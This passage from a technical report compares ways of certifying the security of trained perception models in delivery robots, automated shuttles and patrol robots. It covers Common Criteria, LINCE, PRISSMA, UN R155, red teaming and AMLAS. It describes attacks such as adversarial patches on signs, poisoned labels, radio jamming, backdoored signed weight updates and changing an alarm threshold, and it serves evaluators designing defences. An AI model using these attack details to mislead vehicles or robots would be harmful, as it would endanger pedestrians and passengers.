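1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

An attacker who works the same way for 60 days can try 120 patches and has a 91% chance of success. LINCE's scoring allows for an attacker who works for more than a month, so the method would often pass a robot that such an attacker could fool.

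CCN also assumed that the evaluator already knows the technology and did not budget time for learning a new one. Just reading the research papers that ISO/IEC counted for its attack potential project would take more than three times the budget for the whole evaluation.

A laboratory could use the limited time better with a shared toolbox of adversarial patches. It could also treat the model's weights as part of the implementation covered by the source code review. Five extra days should be enough for an experienced evaluator to run white-box attacks on stored images, but probably not to turn the best attacks into patches that work on a street. The evaluation report should state how many patches the evaluator tried and for how long.

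Germany's BSI has a scheme like Spain's and reported on it at the conference in Rome. These schemes are a reasonable choice for a robot's radio or update server, where an experienced tester can find many common mistakes in a few weeks. For a trained model, they are better for checking known attacks than for finding new ones.

### One delivery robot, two kinds of evaluation

Suppose a company sells a delivery robot that drives along the pavement at walking speed. One trained model labels pavement and road in the camera images, and another detects pedestrians. The robot stores both models on a memory card and receives updates by radio. It has three flaws. Anyone who opens the lid can copy the model files, an outside labeller has tampered with the training data, and a printed patch on a kerb makes the robot mistake the road for pavement.

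| Flaw | Asset-based evaluation | Model-based evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model files that anyone can copy | Very likely to find it | Likely to miss it, because the evaluator already has the model |
| Altered training data | Finds weak access controls at the developer, if they are in scope; misses tampering by a trusted supplier | Finds the effect only if the evaluator tries the right trigger |
| Printed patch | Misses it, unless the robot's correct perception counts as an asset | Can find it, given enough time and skill |

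An asset-based evaluator would open the lid within the first few days, remove the memory card and find that the files are not encrypted. The evaluator would then check whether the robot accepts an altered file. That would be worse than theft because an attacker could replace the pedestrian detector. A model-based evaluator usually gets the files from the developer and so has no reason to look for another way to obtain them. This evaluator might test whether an attacker can copy a model by observing its outputs, but an observer can see little beyond where the robot drives and when it stops, so this would be slower than taking the file from the memory card.

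The open lid also makes the patch easier to design. If an attacker can hire a robot and copy everything needed in an afternoon, the attack no longer receives points for requiring confidential knowledge. Those points decided the verdict at AVA_VAN.3 in the earlier stop-sign example. A model-based evaluator who assumed the model was secret would get the verdict wrong.

The altered training data is the hardest flaw for either evaluator to find. Suppose the labeller removed the boxes around people with yellow rucksacks, much like the employee in the umbrella example. Opening the robot would not reveal this, because the robot does not contain the training data. If the evaluation covers the development site, an asset-based evaluator could inspect the developer's storage and might discover that too many employees can edit the labels. But this labeller had permission to edit them, so the access controls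 worked as intended. A model-based evaluator has no particular reason to test the robot on people with yellow rucksacks. Either evaluator would need the kind of development records that ISO/IEC 26160 might require, which a LINCE evaluator would not receive under the 2018 rules.

The two approaches differ in how they handle the patch. The attacker has not copied or changed a file or touched the robot, and the software is genuine, so an evaluator who tests only the protection of stored data would find nothing wrong. CLR Labs could avoid this gap by treating the camera input or the model's output as an asset whose integrity the robot must protect. But the evaluator would then have to try patches, and the profile would include the attacks on the model that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

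A model-based evaluator has a good chance of finding the patch but may misjudge its effect. If the robot has a separate sensor that detects the drop at the kerb, the robot may stop even though the model identifies only pavement. The evaluator has to test this on the complete robot, because Article 15 applies to systems. An asset-based evaluator who has already taken the robot apart will probably know about the sensor.

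A laboratory that can afford both should therefore start with the assets. If the evaluator can extract the model from the robot, the laboratory must score the patch without points for secrecy. If the model is well protected, the laboratory should still ask the developer for a copy, because a patch designed on another model might also work, and a black-box search could easily miss it.

If the laboratory's budget covers only the asset-based tests, this limit should be stated on the certificate. Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly covers adversarial examples, and prEN 18282 has a separate clause on testing for them. Under Article 42(2), a certificate for the file storage and update process of a company's robot could support a presumption of conformity for those parts, but the company would still need other evidence that a sticker on the kerb cannot send the robot into the road.

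## The French PRISSMA project: security requirements for a whole automated vehicle

The French project PRISSMA tried to set security requirements for a whole automated vehicle and its control centre together. An automated shuttle, for example, may carry a radio from one supplier, a camera system from another and driving software from a third, and staff in the control centre may be able to take over the driving.

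The French automated-vehicle industry launched PRISSMA in 2021 with the ministry for the ecological transition, as part of a national programme to make AI systems secure and certifiable. This history comes from the project's white paper, *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024). The project ended in April 2024. Participants included the research organisation CEA, the vehicle-testing company UTAC and the parts maker Valeo.

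Since 2021, French law has recognised the "automated road transport system", which consists of automated vehicles on a predefined route and supporting installations such as connected traffic lights. The vehicles must first receive their ordinary approval, and the operator must then show that the whole system is safe. PRISSMA's security work also covers vehicles that drive themselves on any road.

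### Security objectives for each part

Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, wrote the main security document, known as deliverable 5.3. They borrow the Common Criteria's vocabulary and give each part of the system its own objectives:

| Part | Main objectives | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Control centres | Resist attacks from the internet and from insiders | Site audit |
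| Developers' sites | The same, plus protection of training data and models | Site audit |
| Communication units | Accept only authentic, fresh and plausible messages; protect privacy | Product evaluation |
| Sensors | Keep data correct and available; prevent replacement by unauthorised hardware | Product evaluation, if the risk analysis finds them critical |
| AI components | Protect the whole development cycle; withstand evasion attacks | Site audit and product evaluation |
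| Complete system | Resist outside attacks | Risk analysis and audit, using the results above |

The requirements for communication units are the most concrete. A unit must check signatures and certificates and reject replayed messages, as under the CAR 2 CAR station profile. It must also log security events, test its own software at start-up and carry out detailed plausibility checks, which that profile makes optional. For example, it should treat a car as suspicious if it makes a U-turn at 100 km/h or if its radio signal is too strong for its stated position.

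Bannour and colleagues first address the lack of a specification for AI components. Developers do not normally define a person as, for example, an object 0.8 to 2.2 metres high with up to four limbs. Instead, the developer must describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to drive, through scenarios with an expected behaviour. A scenario might require a shuttle to stop at a temporary stop sign in heavy rain. An evaluator can test that behaviour, but an attacker can create a situation that no scenario includes.

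The developer must also provide evidence that the model is reliable and explainable, and that the training data are representative, complete and correctly labelled. Bannour and colleagues expect the evaluator to look for recognisable mistakes rather than demand exhaustive proof. Most of these properties concern quality in general, so a model could have all of them and still misread a sign that has an adversarial patch on it.

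Sensors have two objectives but no list of requirements. The requirements would have to come from each system's risk analysis, so two shuttle operators could hold the same camera to different standards.

### Between a 25-day test and the Common Criteria

Bannour and colleagues consider the Common Criteria the most thorough method and the only one recognized internationally. But like the Spanish laboratory jtsec, they consider it too slow for products that change often. They also think the car industry could not afford it.

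The French alternative is CSPN, in which experts attack a product for 25 days, much as in Spain's LINCE scheme. Bannour and colleagues doubt that this gives enough assurance for a machine that can kill people. They propose a compromise that keeps CSPN's security target and 25 days of attacks and adds four tasks from the Common Criteria. The evaluator reviews the security architecture, the functional specification, the user guidance, and the developer's tests and their coverage. If the evaluator finds a flaw, the developer can correct it and the evaluator can test again.

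The authors want the result to match a "high" assurance level. The extra documents should help an evaluator choose better attacks, but they don't give the evaluator more time to carry out those attacks.

That matters most for trained models. The evaluator must survey published evasion attacks on similar models and make at least a minimal attempt to test whether they work. Because a full attempt can be very expensive, the developer helps by arguing that some attacks do not apply. For instance, the developer may well know that the vehicle's tracking software ignores brief errors. But the developer also wants the product to pass, so the evaluator should try some of the attacks the developer rules out.

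Bannour and colleagues rely mainly on the audit of the developer's site to address poisoning. The audit must show that the developer has specific countermeasures, such as data reviews. As in the umbrella example, it may miss a trusted labelling supplier who abuses permitted access.

### What the project tested

PRISSMA's general test campaigns mostly examined how well automated vehicles and test methods work. PRISSMA's *Test reports for the second campaign* describes five trials from early 2023, including augmented-reality trials on a test track and bench tests in degraded conditions. In another campaign, the project ran two prototype vehicles on open roads in Paris.

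The published communications tests examined radios, not trained models. In *Tests Report on the Security and Efficiency of the Communications*, Chopinet, Deniau and colleagues connected a vehicle unit and a roadside unit on a laboratory bench and added a jamming signal, modelled on commercial jammers, that swept repeatedly across the frequencies reserved for vehicle messages. Without jamming, the vehicle unit received roughly 110 messages in ten seconds. At the weakest of three jamming strengths, it received between 15 and 105, depending on how fast the jammer swept. At the strongest, it received almost no messages at most sweep speeds. On a second bench, strong jamming cut the data rate from about 4 megabits per second to at most 0.66.

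Chopinet and colleagues report a ratio of wanted signal to jamming of 75 to 85 decibels. Taken literally, the wanted signal was more than 30 million times as powerful as the jamming, and jamming that weak should hardly disturb a radio. The figures are useful for comparing the settings with one another, but not for estimating how strong a real jammer must be.

A truck stopped at different positions on a test track while the team counted the messages that reached a roadside unit. Most arrived only when the two radios had a clear line of sight. The project had not set a pass mark.

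The planned security tests were more relevant to certification, but the testers could not run them. They wanted to check whether the unit would reject a valid certificate after they altered each of its fields, and whether it would still accept a signed message after they changed it. They had only partial documentation and no help from the manufacturers. Another company lent them a working certificate service, but they still could not load certificates or switch on signing. In a separate test, they could not get units from two manufacturers to exchange messages.

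The results show why the developer's cooperation matters, because without it a laboratory with a fixed budget could spend much of its time just getting a product into the configuration it is supposed to attack. They give no evidence that the signature checks are weak or strong, and Chopinet and colleagues do not blame the products.

### Authentic messages and a deceived camera

In an invented example, a shuttle approaches roadworks with a temporary stop sign that is not on its map. A warning trailer broadcasts a signed message about the sign. The shuttle's communication unit has a certificate based on the CAR 2 CAR station profile, a profile that ANSSI (2026) certified on 15 January 2026. The unit verifies the signature, time and position and passes the message on. But someone has stuck an adversarial patch on the sign, and the camera system reports no stop sign.

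The planner now has two contradictory inputs. What happens depends on its rule:

| Planner's rule | Altered sign, authentic warning | Altered sign, radio jammed | Intact sign, false signed message that the works are over | No works, false signed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the camera | Drives through | Drives through | Stops | Drives on correctly |
| Follow the radio, or the camera if there is no message | Stops | Drives through | Drives through | Stops needlessly |
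| Stop if either reports a stop sign | Stops | Drives through | Stops | Stops needlessly |

A false message can carry a valid signature if an attacker has stolen a key or taken over the trailer, or if the road crew forgot to switch it off. The communication unit checks who sent the message and may reject implausible content, but it cannot detect whether there are roadworks around the corner.

The safest rule here is to stop if either source reports a sign. Suppose the patch makes the camera miss the sign on 30% of approaches and the warning does not arrive on 10%. If these failures are independent, the shuttle fails to stop on 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of approaches. But an attacker who also jams the radio raises this to 30%. The rule also lets anyone with a valid key stop shuttles.

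The planner could treat a missing signal as a warning, but only if the road operator normally broadcasts that the road is clear. The shuttle would then also slow down whenever a parked lorry blocked the signal.

The shuttle can drive through without any certified part failing. The communication unit delivered an authentic message, as claimed. The camera supplier may never have claimed that the system recognises altered signs, and the planner followed its rule. The station profile also assumes that other mechanisms in the vehicle protect the occupants from a corrupted station. If the camera supplier assumes that radio messages will warn of temporary signs, each supplier relies on the other's product, and nobody has evaluated the case where the two products give conflicting information.

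To combine certificates, an evaluator must therefore check that another part or the real surroundings satisfy every assumption behind each certificate. The evaluator must also check that the claims about the parts together imply the claim about the vehicle, in this case that it stops at temporary stop signs even if someone has altered them.

Bannour and colleagues recognise this problem. Under their scheme, a risk analysis identifies the critical parts, each of which needs its own certificate. An auditor then checks the certificates and whether the combination is secure. This audit follows ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for how organisations manage information security. Such an auditor can ask who is responsible for the planner's rule and whether anyone assessed its risks, but would not normally test the vehicle by patching a sign and switching on a jammer. Bannour and colleagues acknowledge that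 audits of large systems cannot go into technical depth.

One of the project's tools, described in Bannour and Haddad's *Reliability of Autonomous Vehicle Systems Implementations*, checks how parts interact. It compares the logs of the real equipment with a formal model of the permitted order of messages, one event at a time. If no path through the model allows the recorded sequence, the equipment has departed from its specification. The tool can also handle separate logs from machines that do not share a clock. It could detect a unit that accepts a message before receiving the certificate, but the roadworks example would pass because every message arrives in the right order.

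### What the Common Criteria offer for combined products

The Common Criteria have two ways to build on earlier evaluations. One, composite evaluation, comes from smart cards, where an application runs on a chip that another laboratory has already evaluated. The chip's laboratory passes on the information that the application's evaluator needs. This evaluator checks that the application uses the chip as the chip's guidance requires, then attacks the finished card. The method would suit a communication unit and its security module well.

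The other way is to use a class of requirements called ACO, for products whose parts have each been evaluated. A base component provides services, and a dependent component uses them. The evaluator compares what the dependent component relies on with what the base component's evaluation covered, tests the interface and looks for new vulnerabilities in the combination. These requirements are grouped into three packages, CAP-A to CAP-C. Even CAP-C covers only attackers of enhanced-basic strength, since the evaluator may have little design information about the base component. The security module's own profile covers moderate attackers, so a combined certificate at CAP-C would cover only weaker attackers than the module's own certificate does.

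Both methods work best when one part uses a well-defined service from another. For example, an evaluator can check that the communication unit authenticates messages for the planner. The planner also needs the camera system to identify the vehicle's surroundings correctly, which no interface specification can guarantee. The camera and the radio do not use each other's services, so an evaluator who examined each connection separately could miss the conflict between them.

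A carmaker could instead define the whole vehicle, or at least the camera, radio and planner together, as one TOE. The evaluator could then directly test the rule for resolving conflicts. But the developer would need design evidence from every supplier, and a change to any part would affect the certificate.

### The rules in force for vehicles

Carmakers do not need a Common Criteria certificate to sell a car. In the EU and many other markets, they must comply with UN Regulation 155. The EU has applied this regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

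The regulation involves two approvals. An authority first assesses the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding, treating and monitoring risks, including those from suppliers. The resulting certificate is valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then present a risk assessment, the protective measures and enough test results to show that the measures work. The authority or its technical service checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer has to watch for attacks and report at least once a year.

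ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the standard that manufacturers commonly use to organise this work. It covers a vehicle's electronics from the first concept to the scrapyard but does not prescribe particular protective measures. Its central method is a threat analysis and risk assessment. For the altered stop sign, the manufacturer would work through these steps:

1. Identify what needs protection, such as correct recognition of the sign, and the possible damage, such as a collision at the roadworks.
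2. Rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. A fatal collision is "severe".
3. Describe how an attacker could cause the damage, and rate how feasible each route is.
4. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
5. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

One of the standard's methods for rating feasibility uses the same five factors as the Common Criteria but divides time into fewer steps. Designing a patch in two weeks with public code scores 4 for time, 3 for expertise and 1 for access, a total of 8. Any total up to 13 is rated highly feasible. If the impact is severe, the standard's example matrix gives the risk the maximum value of 5.

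In a Common Criteria evaluation, a successful attack with this score would make the product fail at every level. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the manufacturer has to choose how to treat the risk and justify that choice. It might add a lidar check and recalculate the risk, or decide to retain the remaining risk. An assessor can challenge the reasoning but has no fixed score at which the car must fail.

| | Common Criteria | UN Regulation 155 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
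|---|---|---|---|
| What is judged | One version of a product, against its security target | The manufacturer's procedures, then a vehicle type | An organisation's engineering process and risk analyses |
| Who looks for attacks | An independent laboratory | Mainly the manufacturer; the authority tests a sample | The developer, or testers the developer chooses |
| Result | Certificate for the product | Certificate for the management system and approval of the vehicle type | Evidence for customers and authorities |
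| Rules specific to trained models | None yet; ISO/IEC 26160 is a draft | None | None |

The process approach has an advantage for composition because the manufacturer has to consider the whole vehicle and keep doing so after the sale, while a laboratory may examine only the radio. However, the manufacturer also does most of the searching for attacks, and a company with excellent procedures could still fail to think of combining a patch with a jammer.

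Neither text excludes trained models. Regulation 155's list of threats includes replacing a sensor and manipulating the information it collects, such as by using a magnet to deceive a gearbox sensor. A patch on a sign fits that description reasonably well, and manufacturers must also consider relevant threats that are not on the list. But the regulation gives no method for testing a patch and sets no limit on how often one may succeed. According to Bannour and colleagues, ISO/SAE 21434 applies fully to the sites where developers train a vehicle's models, but not to a transport service as a whole, because it covers the development of vehicles and not their operating environment.

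The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), in which EU states coordinate on cybersecurity, considers type approval insufficient against threats from suppliers because its main purpose is traffic safety. The group warns that a government could force a supplier to hide malicious functions in a product or an update. The supplier already has access to the vehicle and can bypass many of the required controls. For a trained model, such an update could be a new file of weights with a backdoor and a valid signature.

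### When redundancy makes a weakness acceptable

The case for evaluating the whole vehicle is that a model's error harms passengers only if it makes the vehicle behave dangerously, and other parts often prevent that. In simulated stop-sign tests by Wang and colleagues, for example, the tracking software prevented the original patches from making the car miss its stop. An evaluator who failed every camera system that a patch could deceive might reject vehicles that handle the error well, and might push developers to spend money on improving the model when a second sensor would do more good.

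Redundancy can reduce accidental errors dramatically. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. But suppose 5% of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as thick fog. The chance that both miss the obstacle is then

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

or about six in 10,000. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. An attacker will look for exactly such a cause, so a rate measured in ordinary traffic says little about a deliberate attack. Researchers have already built physical objects that mislead cameras and lidars together.

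The shared cause need not be near either sensor. Gupta and Passerone include data poisoning and corruption of a system's logic among the attacks on vehicle vision. Tampered labels could affect both detectors if developers trained them on the same recordings. The map and the radio are not independent checks on the camera, because both rely on the shuttle's estimate of its position. A false satellite signal could place the shuttle on the wrong road on its map and also make it reject a genuine roadworks warning as too far away.

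After a serious fault, automated vehicles can fall back on a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually a stop, but only if they detect that something is wrong. A deceived model may misidentify a sign with high confidence. Arbaretier and colleagues found that systems for detecting when a vehicle has left its permitted conditions were still prototypes. Stopping also gives no protection if the attacker wants the shuttle to stop, for example on a level crossing.

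An evaluator can still give credit for redundancy by scoring the easiest attack on the whole combination. In the earlier ISO/IEC 25959 example, a patch made with public code scored 6 points. If the shuttle also heeds radio warnings, the attacker needs a jammer. Counted as specialised equipment, it adds 4 points:

6 + 4 = 10

The attack now needs enhanced-basic potential, so the weakness is residual at AVA_VAN.2 but exploitable at AVA_VAN.3. If the evaluator decides that anyone can easily buy a suitable jammer, the jammer counts as standard equipment and the total stays at 6, so the second source of information adds nothing to it.

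Such a score is valid only if the part meant to catch the error belongs to the TOE and the evaluator attacks both parts at once. Otherwise a carmaker could excuse a weak camera by citing a lidar that nobody has tested under attack. The security target should also state what the vehicle does when the two parts disagree.

Tests of a complete vehicle give the most direct evidence for this, but they are slow and expensive. If a shuttle stops correctly in 30 independent runs under a combined attack, its true failure rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. Simulation allows many more runs, but Arbaretier and colleagues report that some systems performed exceptionally well in simulation and then failed in the real world. When they published the white paper in September 2024, the application of PRISSMA's method to a complete system was still to come.

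## Robots and defence systems: assessment without a certificate

A defence ministry that buys forty robots to patrol its own depots needs to know whether an intruder can get past them, but it doesn't need a certificate that other states recognise. It may be able to give testers the model, the training data and a real depot to work in. It could send in a team of attackers, calculate a trust score or demand a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robots are secure.

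The examples below use a hypothetical patrol robot. A trained detector looks for people in the camera images, and the robot alerts the guards when the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold.

### A red team with full access

A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, adapted the practice to systems with a trained component. They work at Sandia National Laboratories in the US and offer the method as a starting point. Their paper includes no trial on a real system. The method has eight steps:

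1. Agree on the goal, the rules and the attacker to assume.
2. Assemble a team that includes experts in machine learning and in attacks on it.
3. Collect documents, interview the developers and search public sources.
4. Find every point where someone could influence the model.
5. Look for weaknesses at those points and in the model itself, and plan the tests.
6. Carry out the attacks and performance tests, and record the effects on the whole system.
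7. Judge what the successful attacks would do to the mission, and propose remedies.
8. Write the report.

The team must be independent of both the developers and the people who run the mission, so that its members can report bad news without fearing for their careers. If the seventh step reveals a gap, the team can repeat any earlier step. Unlike Spain's LINCE scheme, the method sets no limit on working days.

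Much of the work concerns the infrastructure around the model, meaning the stored files, settings, software libraries and data connections. An attacker could replace the patrol robot's model file or alter the images on their way to the detector. Changing one number might be enough. If someone raises the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, the robot still drives its rounds and sends video but hardly ever alerts the guards. This attack takes no knowledge of machine learning, whereas designing a patterned shirt that hides its wearer from the detector takes skill.

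Smith and colleagues assume that a separate assessment covers the cybersecurity of the whole system, including how an intruder gains and keeps access. The red team can therefore show what happens after someone changes the threshold, but the buyer needs that separate assessment to learn how hard it is to reach the file.

The team also checks the model's ordinary performance. It compares the training data with data from the place of use and, if possible, retrains the model independently. It then rates the risk as high, medium or low in four areas: the data, the model, its maintenance after deployment, and trust in its outputs. Withholding the data is a reason for a high-risk rating, which gives the developer an incentive to cooperate.

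A model can get a medium rating for trust by having any one of expert-checked explanations, defences against attack or a measure of its own uncertainty. A robot with an uncertainty measure and no defences could get a medium rating even if every intruder can hide from it by wearing a particular shirt. The buyer therefore has to read the attack results as well.

The final report must be detailed enough for others to reproduce the attacks and the performance tests. It must also state what the team could not examine for lack of access, and what risk that leaves. The paper ranks how badly each part of the assessment needs each resource, for example:

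| Resource | Infrastructure | Performance | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Source code for training | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| Installed component | Critical | High | High |
| Real operating environment | Critical | Low | Low |

"Critical" means that the team cannot complete that part satisfactorily without the resource. A robot maker who bought a finished detector may have no training data to hand over, which would leave two of the three parts incomplete. Giving the real environment low priority for attacks on the model is harder to justify. A shirt that fools the detector in stored images may fail under a depot's floodlights, as many patches for road signs failed on commercial cars.

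A red team is most useful to a buyer with a small number of systems and a known mission. It can combine a changed setting with a patterned shirt in one attack. It can also discover problems that an evaluator working from a security target might never consider, such as guards ignoring the robot after too many false alarms.

### One score for a whole robot

DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021), in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, looked for measures that cover a complete robot and found only measures for parts of one. They therefore outlined a combined model with five layers, each scored from 0 to 1:

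| Layer | Basis for the score |
|---|---|
| System | Common Criteria level, EAL1 to EAL5 |
| Hardware | Integrity of the chip design |
| Software | Impact of known types of weakness |
| Cognitive robustness | Size of the input change that the trained model withstands |
| Supplier | A scorecard of the kind large companies use for their suppliers |

They criticise the Common Criteria as static and liable to cover only a small part of a system. Their example is the INTEGRITY separation kernel, the core of an operating system, which passed at EAL6+ in an evaluation that left out device drivers and applications. But their own system score has the same problem. A robot could score highly because a laboratory examined its kernel thoroughly, although the kernel does not affect whether the detector picks up an intruder.

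For cognitive robustness, the survey recommends techniques such as CLEVER, which estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the model's answer. Let *g* be the lead of the correct answer over a rival answer, and *L* the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink as the image changes. Then no change smaller than

*g* / *L*

can put the rival ahead. With a lead of 0.6 and a rate of 3, the model withstands any change smaller than 0.2. CLEVER estimates *L* from a sample of nearby images, so the true rate may be higher and the safe distance shorter. A related technique, CNN-Cert, calculates a guaranteed bound instead. Either result is more informative about slight changes to a digital image than about a shirt that changes one area drastically.

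Within each layer, DiLuoffo and Michalson multiply the level by three factors: the attacker's reward, the damage and the likelihood of an attack. Taken literally, the formula gives a better score when the danger is greater. A level of 0.8 with all three factors at 0.5 gives 0.1, and if an attack becomes certain, the score doubles to 0.2. Users of the formula would have to define the factors so that a higher value means less danger.

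The survey speaks of summing the layers and then links them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities that influence one another, with a table of probabilities for each. It doesn't propose a weighted average, but a buyer who wants a single number might well calculate one. The following scores are invented:

| Layer | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hardware | 0.9 | 0.7 |
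| Software | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cognitive robustness | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Supplier | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **0.74** | **0.70** |
| **Minimum** | **0.1** | **0.7** |

Robot A has the highest average, although almost any patterned shirt may defeat it. If the buyer gives cognitive robustness half the weight of each of the other layers, Robot A's average rises to 0.81. An attacker needs only one weakness, so good chips do not make up for a detector that is easy to deceive.

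Under a minimum rule, a robot's overall score is its lowest layer score, so Robot B wins clearly. A buyer could also set a threshold, such as 0.5 in every layer, and compare averages only among the robots that pass. A Common Criteria verdict works much like a minimum rule, because one successful attack below the required attack potential makes the product fail.

Taking the minimum score across layers works only if the scores are comparable, and nobody has shown that 0.7 on a supplier's scorecard means the same as 0.7 for robustness. The rule also treats layers separately, so it would miss an attack that combines weaknesses in a mediocre supplier and mediocre software. It could also reject a robot for a weak camera even if its thermal sensor reliably detects the people the camera misses.

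A Bayesian network can represent such connections, but someone has to supply the probabilities. If overall trust depends directly on five layers with five levels each, its probability table needs 5⁵ = 3,125 rows. DiLuoffo and Michalson limit the number of direct influences for this reason, and leave defining the metrics for a working model to future research.

Scores are most useful early in a purchase. A buyer with thirty candidate robots cannot have a red team test each one, but could discard those that score below a threshold in any layer. The five scores should stay visible, since a single total would hide the reason for a rejection.

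### A claim and the evidence for it

An assurance case is a claim about a system, supported by arguments and evidence. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence such as a test report at the end of each branch. The tree also records the assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this idea to trained components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrated the method with a road-sign detector. The developer first defines the component's role in the vehicle and turns the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model. The next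 stages cover the data, the training and tests on new inputs. Finally, the developer checks that the model still meets the requirements once it is part of the vehicle. Each of the six stages has a template argument for the developer to complete.

AMLAS is a safety method. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York explains in *1.4 Impact of security on safety* that security in general is not its focus, but that a safety argument must consider attacks that create hazards. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, gives more detail on attacks in SCSC-153B, its list of objectives for autonomous systems. Objective ARC1-4 is that the system tolerates "adversarial attempts to disrupt the computation". These attempts include altered inputs, poisoned data, tampered pre-trained networks and compromised software libraries.

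For the patrol robot, the main claim might be: "An attacker of moderate strength cannot make clothing that lets an intruder pass within 30 metres of the robot unreported in more than 5% of attempts." It would need evidence of several kinds:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers searched hard enough for patterns | An independent team's log of methods, hours and failed designs, with full access to the model | A new method of attack |
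| The best pattern rarely works on the real robot | 59 independent runs in depot conditions without a miss | Light or distances that the tests left out |
| Nobody planted a backdoor in training | Records of data sources, label checks and scans of any pre-trained network | A trigger that nobody tried |
| Another sensor catches most misses | Tests of the thermal sensor with the same clothing | Clothing that also blocks body heat |
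| Nobody can change the model or threshold unnoticed | Attempts to install altered files | A stolen signing key |

If 59 runs produce no miss, the formula used earlier for fake fingers gives an upper limit of just under 5% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the pattern tested. For all other patterns, the main claim depends on the search, which nobody can reduce to one number.

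The developer must also avoid testing the robot on examples it was trained on. In AMLAS, the developer may respond to a failed test by revising the robustness requirements, collecting more data and improving the model. If the developer trains the robot on the testers' shirts, the testers need new designs for the next round. If the developer relaxes the 5% limit instead, the case should record the change and the reason.

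AMLAS has spread beyond its authors. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published cases for wildfire detection by satellite and emergency braking for pedestrians. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) adds a case for the part of Baidu Apollo that predicts how other road users will move. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to software that learns by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. In defence, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. That assurance becomes stricter as humans move from taking each decision to supervising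 the system.

Wide use does not show that the arguments are right. In 2022 the Safety Critical Systems Club did not yet consider its objectives "proven through use", although several projects had applied them. It published a fourth version in 2024. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still see gaps to close before AI-based autonomous systems reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. A developer who completes every part of a template may still argue convincingly about the wrong risk, and Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

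Unlike a list of passed tests, an assurance case shows how the evidence fits together. A reviewer can see that the robot's safety depends on the thermal sensor and ask for the test with insulated clothing.

### What the buyer gains and loses

| | Common Criteria | Red team | Trust score | Assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Shared methods and scoring, with room for judgement | Others can repeat the reported attacks but may not find the same ones | Same inputs give the same total; assessors may choose different inputs | Others can check the reasoning; two authors may argue differently |
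| Independence | Accredited laboratory, reviewed by a certification body | Separate team, but no certification body | Depends on who supplies the scores | Weak if the developer is the only author and reviewer |
| Cost | High, and rises with the level | Open-ended; rises if resources are missing | Low for the sum, high if the inputs need new tests | Spread over the whole development |
| Comparing products | Good within one protection profile | Poor, unless the team and mission are the same | Easy, but misleading if the scales differ | Poor, unless the buyer sets the claim |

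Exact costs are hard to find. According to a 2006 US briefing cited by DiLuoffo and Michalson, an EAL4 evaluation cost $175,000 to $750,000 and took seven months to two years. Prices have surely changed since. A trust score isn't necessarily a cheap alternative, because its system layer uses a Common Criteria level, and a robot without a certificate would need either an evaluation or a substitute for that level.

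The Common Criteria remain the better choice for a part with a clear specification and many buyers, such as the robot's radio. Their rules also protect a buyer without its own experts, because the other methods require the buyer to judge whether the red team was competent, the weights make sense or the argument is sound.

A defence buyer can combine the methods. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) treat test results as evidence for an assurance case in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, which is written partly for people who buy such systems. They consider tests that use knowledge of the system's internals better for single components, and tests that observe only inputs and outputs often better for the whole system. For the patrol robot, a red team could use the model's weights to design a shirt, then have someone walk past the robot in it.

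The buyer can also make the results easier to compare by writing the main claim for all bidders. If every bidder must support the same 5% limit, against the same attacker and in the same depot, one red team can spend the same number of days testing each robot. The ministry would then have written something close to a protection profile, but it would still have to judge for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

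## A model that is retrained: how long a certificate holds

Suppose a supplier has a camera system certified at AVA_VAN.2 under the EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme. The system reads traffic signs, and its trained model is part of the TOE. In the first winter, the model often misses stop signs with snow on them. The supplier adds 5,000 pictures of snowy signs, retrains the model and sends the new weights to 10,000 cars, which now run a version that no laboratory has tested.

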